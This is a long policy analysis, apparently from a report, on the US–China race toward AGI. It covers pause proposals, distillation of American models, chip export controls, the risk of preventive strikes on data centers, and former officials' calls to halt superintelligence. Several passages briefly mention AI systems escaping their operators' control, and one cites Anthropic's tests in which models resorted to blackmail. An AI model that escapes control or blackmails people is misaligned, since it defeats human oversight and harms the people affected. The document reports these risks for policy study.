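In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if China did not pause as well, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) had reported a similar argument from the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, who warned that a pause could give foreign adversaries the upper hand. By August 2026 more than 1,300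 AI workers had called for slower development, and people inside the administration were responding, "What about China?"

Vance admitted uncertainty in his answer, though people often repeat the answer as a case for speed. He later sounded more hesitant. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person, but it is unclear from this whether he had changed his mind about a pause.

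In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the American and Chinese governments to slow AI down together, but both refused. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

China's refusal is good evidence that it would not slow down on those terms, but weaker evidence about what it would do if the United States had already slowed down. Chinese officials had obvious reasons to suspect a trick. The proposal came from companies that were ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined it with a request to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his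 warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

Chinese officials also saw risks in AI. Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) that China's minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six dangers of AI, including one to the political regime. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the Times that China seemed more willing to discuss arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defense because it knew it was behind.

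Drexel was pessimistic about agreements because of China's "diplomatic intransigence" more than the difficulty of verification. Of the four areas he studied, he rated the chance of cooperation highest on catastrophic risks, at "medium-low", and lowest on government surveillance, at "negligible". He still wanted the United States to continue talks on AI safety and on AI in nuclear command, though he expected little from them. The arms control debate had shown that the difficulty of verification is a weaker objection to limits on the largest training runs than to a general treaty.

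### Whether Beijing wants AGI

On April 16, 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard two different accounts of Chinese ambitions. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, described China as an adversary that plans to overtake the United States by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Chan (2026) thinks they want AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services. Their "AI Plus" initiative promotes these uses, and a new $138 billion state venture fund prioritizes robots.

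Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, makes the same case, so it isn't independent confirmation. But other analysts have reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China as investing more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event asked whether the United States was "racing toward the wrong finish line".

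The hawks can point to Chinese companies and institutes that do want AGI. Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his ultimate aim was superintelligence. A state can also help its companies reach AGI without adopting the goal itself, by giving them money, electricity and chips.

Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or some $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The gap could mean that China is not trying to reach AGI first, or that it would like to but lacks the chips and capital. Chan thinks both policy and scarcity matter. A government set on AGI would probably move scarce chips from ordinary users to one or two laboratories, and there is no public sign that Beijing has done so.

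The public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the Chinese state is mostly pursuing other goals. That could change quickly. Beijing released its 2017 AI plan soon after AlphaGo beat top Go players, and another dramatic American success could have a similar effect. Americans who race because they think China is already racing could therefore help push the Chinese state to pursue AGI.

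### The size of the lead

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in chips. This was roughly right, though a gap between the models remains.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, is about three months behind the best publicly available models whose weights are secret. Two months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long. Jackie Singh, who writes a security newsletter, objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) that nobody outside the laboratories can measure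 who is winning. She is right about unreleased models, and since the American companies have stronger models than those they have released, the public figures may understate their lead.

The House committees said in November that China could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the six months the committees cited. The more important difference between the models is that Anthropic could choose who used Mythos, while anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

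The United States is much further ahead in computing power. One of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). This advantage should help American companies run more copies of their models and more experiments, but so far it has not given their models a long lead.

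That is a problem for the premise that a lead allows time for safety. Drexel argues a version of this premise, that "near-equal capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous" because two close rivals will each drop standards to get ahead. He also thinks China's poor safety culture is the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and that outcompeting China may therefore do more for safety than diplomacy. But American and Chinese models were close to equal in December 2026, after American companies had spent enormous sums over 20 months to go faster, so any danger from near-equality remained.

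A three-month lead also leaves little time for safety tests, and the government has not always wanted to use that time for testing. In May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order for a 90-day safety review of new models, after the venture capitalist David Sacks and others argued that the review would help Chinese competitors. That decision was racing in the strict sense, because it gave up a safety check to go faster than China.

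### Does a faster leader pull its rival along?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask an American model to solve 100,000 programming problems, then train its own model to imitate the answers and explanations. That costs far less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The developer can do this without stealing the American model's weights, as long as it collects enough answers before the company notices.

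In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already described campaigns against its models that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for the Chinese company MiniMax. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but it breaks the American companies' terms of service when a competitor does it.

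Experts and officials disagree about how much distillation explains China's gains. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) points out that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady seven months, and argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap. Chan replied at the same hearing that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognize. A steady gap could also come from published research, smuggled chips or engineers moving between companies. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

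If China keeps up by copying, as Mahmood's explanation has it, American progress moves China forward too, which is a problem for anyone who wants to race. The dates below are invented. In them, racing brings an American AGI forward by two years, and China either works alone or copies American models after six months.

| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States reaches AGI | January 2031 | January 2029 |
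| China reaches AGI working alone | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| China reaches AGI by copying | July 2031 | July 2029 |

If China works alone, racing increases the American lead from one year to three. If China copies American models, the lead stays at six months and China gets AGI two years sooner. Copying also weakens the premise that China will not stop, because a country that depends on American models would slow down when those models stopped improving. Ben Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America paces itself misread Beijing's capabilities.

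The truth is probably between the two cases. Chinese laboratories can do good research of their own, so an American pause would not stop them, but they would lose a valuable source of training data. Racing might still be worthwhile if six months were enough to gain a lasting advantage, since six months brings twice as much progress when the AI industry moves twice as fast. It would also be more worthwhile if the United States could prevent copying.

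That gives someone who believes Mahmood more reason to invest in security than in speed. Elbaum (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can learn from the public models those systems are built on. A company could reduce copying by giving its best models only to customers it has checked, but it would lose sales and still need to guard the weights. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal weights, but he took that claim from the Harris brothers' 2025 study, so his testimony adds no new evidence.

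### Speed, or keeping chips from China

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, is one of the clearest supporters of speed. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), promising that the department would adopt the best models at a "rapid wartime pace". Like Hegseth's January strategy, his remarks concern putting AI into the armed forces. Michael also wants limits on what companies release. In C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, he worried that models such as Mythos were "cyber weapons". He later threatened to use export controls against American AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

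Other hawks are more interested in slowing China down. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, discussed export controls at the Hudson Institute. Quaggin reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026) that Banks called the AI race "a moral race for our country" and Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain. Their language was as warlike as anyone's, but the policy they discussed was denying China chips. Instead of a crash program, Mahmood asked for better-staffed government AI offices and common standards for defending against distillation.

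Chip controls can widen the gap with China without any American laboratory going faster or skipping a test. Amodei could therefore ask for both chip controls and a slowdown without contradiction, since the controls would give American companies more time to be careful. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies using data centers abroad. Beijing may find such controls as threatening as a race, but they need not make American AI less safe.

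The hawks split most sharply over whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China. Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until early 2026, wanted the world to depend on an "American tech stack" of chips, software and models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to keep the Chinese market. They had some influence on Trump. He blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but after meeting Huang that July, he allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In December he also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the administration's export control policy "incoherent".

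The case for selling AI chips to China is that a ban creates customers for Huawei. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Chan thinks American controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run and may have sped up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. The weakness of this case is that in 2014, long before the controls, China had already set out to lead in chips by 2030. Access to good Nvidia chips today is unlikely to make Beijing give up that goal. Chinese companies can buy American chips to train models now while continuing to build replacements.

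Selling advanced chips to China makes little sense to someone who thinks AGI is near, because the short run matters most, but it is more defensible to someone who expects a contest lasting decades, because it keeps Chinese companies on American technology. Sacks's position is harder to defend as a way to win a race to AGI, because he opposed safety reviews on the grounds that they might help China but supported selling China the hardware it most needed.

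The case for restricting chipmaking equipment is stronger than the case for restricting chips. Chan says that China's main near-term bottleneck is manufacturing advanced chips. Chinese plants cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so they use older ones that ruin more chips and make each one more expensive. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Until then, equipment controls limit how many chips China can make, while each H200 sold to China reduces the shortage.

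## 2025 and 2026: whether a bid for AGI dominance would provoke an attack

China could respond to a US bid for AGI dominance by attacking, though people who want to win the race mostly expect it to respond by going faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted sabotage in March 2025, and over the following year researchers at RAND and elsewhere studied when a leader would rather attack a rival than come second. They started from an old theory about why declining countries go to war. In August 2026 a CNAS researcher asked officials to work out when the United States might attack China.

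### Why a declining state might fight

Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens's growing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces to him the idea that uneven growth between states causes wars. A more recent example is Germany in 1914, whose generals expected Russia to finish a large program of railways and army expansion by about 1917. Some argued that if war had to come, it had better come soon.

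Fear of decline does not fully explain such wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so the rising state should be able to buy its rival off, but it cannot make a believable promise. Suppose two countries claim the same islands. The declining country would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war over them today, but only a 20 percent chance in five years. The rising country could hand over every island now and promise never to take them back. But both governments know that in five years it will be strong enough to break that promise, and that no court will stop it. The declining country may therefore prefer a 70 percent chance of winning the islands now to being given islands it cannot keep.

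Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon gave the standard account of it in 1995. AGI could make the problem worse by shifting power faster. Economies usually overtake one another over decades, which gives governments time to rearm, find allies and adjust. If AGI let one country overtake another in two years, a rival that waited to see how the leader behaved might respond too late.

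### What a leader would weigh

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper released in May. By early October, RAND had published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They set aside whether AGI is technically close and examined what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. They identified four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes at length in *Import AI 430*.

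The first variable is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash found the danger of an attack greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. A country can tolerate a rival growing richer if the wealth does not bring military superiority, and it can tolerate a temporary disadvantage if it expects to catch up. If armed forces and businesses take ten years to put AGI to use, the country that is behind has most of that time to copy it.

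The second question is whether an attack would delay the rival long enough to matter, which is hard to judge beforehand. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret weapons program. An attack on a data center would destroy chips, but the engineers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the model elsewhere.

The third is what the attacker would risk. Between the United States and China the largest risk is nuclear war, but an attacker could also lose trade and anger allies. Data centers also serve many customers who have nothing to do with AGI. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers disrupted banking, business and consumer services in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. An attacker that meant to hit only an AI project could easily shut down a country's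 payment systems as well, and the victim would probably base its response on all the damage.

The fourth is whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. A government that expects its rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands once it is stronger, has less to lose by fighting now. The leading country's statements about its aims strongly affect that expectation. A Chinese official who wanted to argue that conflict was inevitable could quote 2025 statements about American dominance from the White House and SCSP.

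### How likely is it?

Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This complicates the American debate, which usually focuses on whether China would attack a leading United States, because the United States would have the monopoly to preserve if it built AGI first.

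The atomic bomb is the closest historical test of that finding, and it supports the low estimate more than the ranking. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly. In 1963 American officials considered military action against China's nuclear program and sounded out the Soviets, who were not interested. China tested a bomb the following year. The United States had strong reasons to act in both cases but held back, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

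A calculation with invented numbers helps to show why most leaders would wait and what might change their minds. Suppose a government rates domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and a general war as a loss of 200. Any strike also brings a loss of 5 in trade and goodwill, and it halves the chance of domination. If the government thinks domination is 40 percent likely, waiting has an expected loss of 40. If it thinks a strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a general war, striking has an expected loss of 35: 5 in trade and goodwill, 10 from the risk of war, and 20 from the remaining risk of domination.

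| Believed chance that the rival's AGI leads to domination | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking, if the chance of general war is 5% | Cost of striking, if the chance of general war is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| 80% | 80 | 55 | 85 |

Striking has a lower expected harm than waiting only when the government thinks domination is fairly likely and general war is unlikely. The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the rival has spread its project over many sites, so that a strike reduces the chance of domination by only a tenth, waiting has the lower expected harm in every row. The same is true if the government considers a general war ten times as bad as domination, which is a reasonable view of a war between nuclear powers.

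The calculation also suggests why a country that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than a rival that didn't. It might trust its new systems to disrupt any retaliation, and so consider a ruinous war less likely. It would also know what AGI could do, which its rival could only guess at.

Clark concludes from the RAND study that if attack becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, people who explain the technology to governments may be making war more likely. He does not think keeping leaders uninformed is obviously better, and he is right, because they would probably learn about AGI anyway, perhaps from a rival's announcement. But the study gives advisers a reason to be precise when they brief a president, and to distinguish the claim that AGI may transform the economy over 15 years from the claim that whoever builds it first will rule the world.

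### Lowering a rival's fear

Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective. If AGI depends on very large amounts of computing, they want "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no single site is worth attacking. MAIM requires nearly the opposite, since it relies on projects staying vulnerable.

Promises of restraint could reduce adversaries' fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain that advantage and want to use it, reassuring them would be hard and might take a lot of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. More realistically, they are worried but unsure, and reassurance only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would fight.

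In the invented example, with a 5 percent chance of general war, a strike stops being worthwhile for Beijing once it puts the chance of domination below 30 percent. A promise that lowered Beijing's estimate from 40 percent to 25 would be enough. The commitment problem would remain, but a promise can prevent a war even if Beijing only partly believes it. The larger difficulty is political, because a president would have to give up some freedom of action to reassure China while the official aim is dominance.

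A RAND paper, which an Argentine army engineering school summarized under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, classifies possible responses to a rival that seems about to win. It concentrates on preventive actions against the rival's AI program, and uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what would lead a government to choose them. Uncertainty about what AGI will do might make a leader fear the worst and strike, but it might equally make the leader unwilling to risk a war over a danger of unknown size and timing. The paper also covers a state that has already built AGI and faces challenges to its new position, the situation that worried Burdette and Demelash most.

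### What players do in war games

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reports that in one war game about a race to superintelligence, the "runners-up" regularly went to war directly. The explanation it gives is that no treaty protects other countries' independence once someone has superintelligence, so those left behind would feel justified in attacking.

War games show what players think of doing, but they're poor evidence of how likely those actions are, partly because players have no cities to lose. In a game about radically transformative AI, players are also told at the start that the technology is decisive, which is the belief that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous.

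RAND's Two Moonshots exercise is more informative because its participants disagreed about whether AGI gave a first-mover advantage. Smith and colleagues report that those who thought it did wanted a more aggressive response to China, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. So two officials with the same intelligence report could disagree about whether to bypass those procedures because one used "AGI" to mean a good automated office worker and the other used it to mean a superintelligence.

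*The Manhattan Trap* also discusses the conditions under which the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. One possibility is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough not to risk an attack. But that requires a very close race in which both sides put nearly everything into speed, which makes accidents more likely even as it makes a deliberate attack less likely. A large American lead could allow time for safety, but it would give China more reason to attack.

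### Fearon: AGI will not cancel the nuclear stalemate

The fear of domination assumes that AGI could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, who wrote the 1995 account of the commitment problem, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it almost certainly could not. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument applies to all of them.

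Fearon notes that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon reasons that if America's existing wealth does not allow it to conquer North Korea, extra wealth from AGI will not allow it to conquer China.

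To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. As an invented example, if 1,000 independent steps were each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. The defender can lower the odds further with decoys. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might help for a while, but the enemy can disconnect the most important parts from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

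A perfect defense is harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a country that stops trusting its missiles can deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. Fearon adds that if smugglers can get huge volumes of drugs into a country, a desperate government might get small nuclear weapons in too.

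Fearon compares arguments that ignore these limits to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, such as brainwashing the other country's leaders, then no policy offers protection, and it would make as much sense to destroy all AI research worldwide. He concludes that neither "wonder weapons" nor a general shift in power, the first two problems on Mitre and Predd's list, is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attack. He worries more about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

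This is the best available argument against racing for dominance and against attacking to prevent it, because it implies that the winner would have less to gain. It is convincing about invasion and national survival, but China might care about more than those. Fearon accepts that AGI could help whoever gets it first to seize or hold smaller territories, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. A Chinese government that cared intensely about Taiwan might run such a risk before American AI made the island easier to defend.

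Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. A nuclear arsenal deters a foreign government but not an AI that has escaped its operators, so a rival that feared an American laboratory would lose control of its AI would still have a reason to act, even if it accepted his argument. Some of the countermeasures he describes are also alarming even if they preserve deterrence, such as governments hiding nuclear weapons in each other's cities.

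### The rest of the Perry World House and RAND volume

Karl Mueller of RAND starts from the possibility that Fearon is right and leaders don't believe him. He sorts the ways of preventing an attack on an AGI project into three approaches:

- **Protect and preempt.** Make the attack look unlikely to succeed, by hardening or hiding facilities and by recovering quickly.
- **Threaten and respond.** Make the attack too costly, by promising retaliation.
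- **Reassure and reward.** Make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about the project.

Retaliation is the least reliable of these against the attacks that seem most likely. A government can easily tell who launched a missile, but it may never find out who corrupted its training run or whether an engineer's death was an assassination. A threat to punish small or deniable attacks is also hard to believe, since few leaders would start a war over a failed training run. Protection works even when the attacker is unknown, but a rival may see a hidden and fortified project as a sign of bad intentions, so protection probably needs to be combined with some reassurance. Mueller later helped expand the protective approach into a wider plan for surviving the transition to AGI, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger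 and Mueller, 2026).

Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race because she thinks the most dangerous time is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a quick, transparent race would shorten it. Burdette and Demelash found that expectations of rapid change make attack more likely. Both could be right, since Kreps is writing about how long the uncertainty lasts, and Burdette and Demelash are writing about how quickly power shifts afterwards. The safest course might be for AGI to arrive soon and openly, then take many years to change armies and economies. Racing would only help with AGI's arrival, and probably only if the racers were open about their progress, which is a demanding condition because secrecy is common in races.

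Miles Brundage proposes common safety and security standards with graded penalties for breaking them, from losing access to advanced chips up to military threats by a coalition. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the coalition would be responding to the breach of a known rule. A government could avoid attack by keeping the rule, whereas under a policy of preventive attack it might be bombed simply for doing well in AI development. His distinction is sound if the United States and China have both agreed to the standards, but if a coalition without China wrote them, Beijing would probably see little difference.

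Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for a way to reduce the fear that could provoke an attack. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and an inspector would have to see both a country's military and its economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. If that worked, China would have less reason to fear an American data center that was designing drugs. The proposal suits specialized military systems better than AGI, however, because a single AGI could both design drugs and plan air campaigns.

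### Should the United States plan to attack?

Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration who is now at CNAS, published a report on August 27, 2026, that brought the idea of an American attack into the newspapers. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and describes five mechanisms through which it could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

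1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over what people around the world read and believe
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the others

These mechanisms can reduce a country's power as well as increase it. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically produce dominance, because its owner would still have to use it to do valuable tasks more cheaply than other methods could, which would not always be possible. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal there that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

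His framework is useful for judging when an attack might come. It has four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and finally both do. Burdette and Demelash's finding points to the third phase, when one country has a monopoly to preserve, although most people worry about the second.

One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that officials run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington would try to stop China from building AGI. They would consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes on data centers before China had AGI. This goes considerably further than SCSP's January 2025 request for options against AGI systems that an enemy was already using as weapons. Because American models are still ahead, Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps from China's work on robots.

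The South China Morning Post reported the idea after Stokes spoke at an online event on September 3. Its headline, "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first", spread through reposts such as Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!* The next day, Wilkins (2026) covered it for Futurism in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The headlines were accurate but left out how cautious Stokes was. He wanted agencies to start by working out what intelligence they would need to justify strikes. In the report, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

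William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that attacking Chinese data centers would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb them over what they might do in the future. Stokes does not dispute the danger, and his own analysis adds to Hartung's case. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, preventing a Chinese AGI is worth less, but the chance of nuclear war is just as high. The attack might also not work for long, because Chinese engineers could rebuild with what they had learned.

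The exercise could still be useful. Officials may have only a few days to make the real decision, and studying the options beforehand might show them that none of the military ones would achieve much. An exercise could also distinguish between two meanings of "stop". If China were about to control an AGI, the United States would be attacking to prevent a loss of power. If a Chinese AGI were escaping control, the Chinese government would want to stop it too, so calling Beijing might be far more useful than attacking. The disadvantage is that the planning is public, which gives Chinese officials another reason to bury and disperse their data centers. That would make a strike less effective and monitoring harder.

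Stokes proposes that, as a less dangerous fallback, the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China gets it first. He considers this justified because China has repeatedly taken American technology, but he warns that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organized to steal technical secrets. If they could relearn how, a Chinese lead might last only months, and the United States would have much less reason to consider bombing.

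## October 2025 onward: former officials argue against a race to superintelligence

In October 2025, Admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice signed a call for nobody to build superintelligence yet. Mullen had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Rice had been Obama's national security adviser. CBS News reported both names, on a list that also included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes asked officials to plan how they might stop China from building AGI.

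### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on October 22, 2025, that soon had almost 65,000 signatures, seven of them from former members of Congress. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

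The organizers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition is weaker than the usual one, since a system could meet it by narrowly beating the best human at six tasks in ten. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or what the United States should do if China continues, so signatories might favor either a treaty with inspections or a unilateral American halt. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

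Hardin quotes neither Mullen nor Rice. Their signatures show little more than that they think superintelligence is too dangerous to build under present conditions. Someone can hold that view and still want stricter chip controls and more AI in the Navy.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director on Obama's National Security Council, called AGI a common challenge for all of humanity and said nobody should unleash it until its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

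The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people can want some regulation and also want to beat China.

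### Mark Beall: one race to win, another to survive

Mark Beall, who also signed, had made a fuller argument that June in written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, later co-founded Gladstone AI, and by 2025 was working for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall (2025) said the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted to win it through "deregulation and acceleration". The second was toward superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived", because a system without guardrails could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses no matter who built it.

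He proposed to protect American technology from theft, promote its use at home and among allies, and prepare for superintelligence. Preparing might include a narrow treaty with China, if the two countries could find a way to verify it.

Beall was milder in person. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), he left the line about survival out of his opening statement and promised steps to "assure American victory". He added a proposal for a classified government program to measure how likely advanced systems are to escape control or serve as weapons. He would consider talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. When a congressman asked whether regulation would slow America down, he answered that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so the United States could keep its lead partly by slowing China.

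The two races are hard to separate because the same companies run both, on the same chips. A model trained to write software for banks may also be good at designing the next model. Faster permits and lighter rules for the commercial race would therefore speed up the second race too, unless someone can say where the first ends. Beall's best answer is his testing program, though officials would still need to agree beforehand on which test results would mean stopping. In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he described the second race as one toward "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself". If AGI is included, much of what the companies hope to sell belongs to the second race.

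The other two witnesses disagreed with him. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, warned that America could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it. Jack Clark of Anthropic called winning necessary but not sufficient. He cited Anthropic's blackmail tests and said Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China.

### Eight possible worlds

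Jake Sullivan has endorsed neither a ban nor an all-out race. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by *Foreign Affairs* on January 27, argued that every confident AI policy depends on a hidden guess about the future. Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, had built AI systems for the government. In the full text, which Kritik Bakis republished that February, they ask three questions:

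- Will AI progress reach superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, with systems brilliant at some tasks and poor at others?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it planning to imitate and sell cheaply later?

Two answers to each question make eight worlds, and each world favors a different policy.

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | What the United States should do |
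|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced, and discuss mutual restraint with China |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, and pace development so that safety keeps up |
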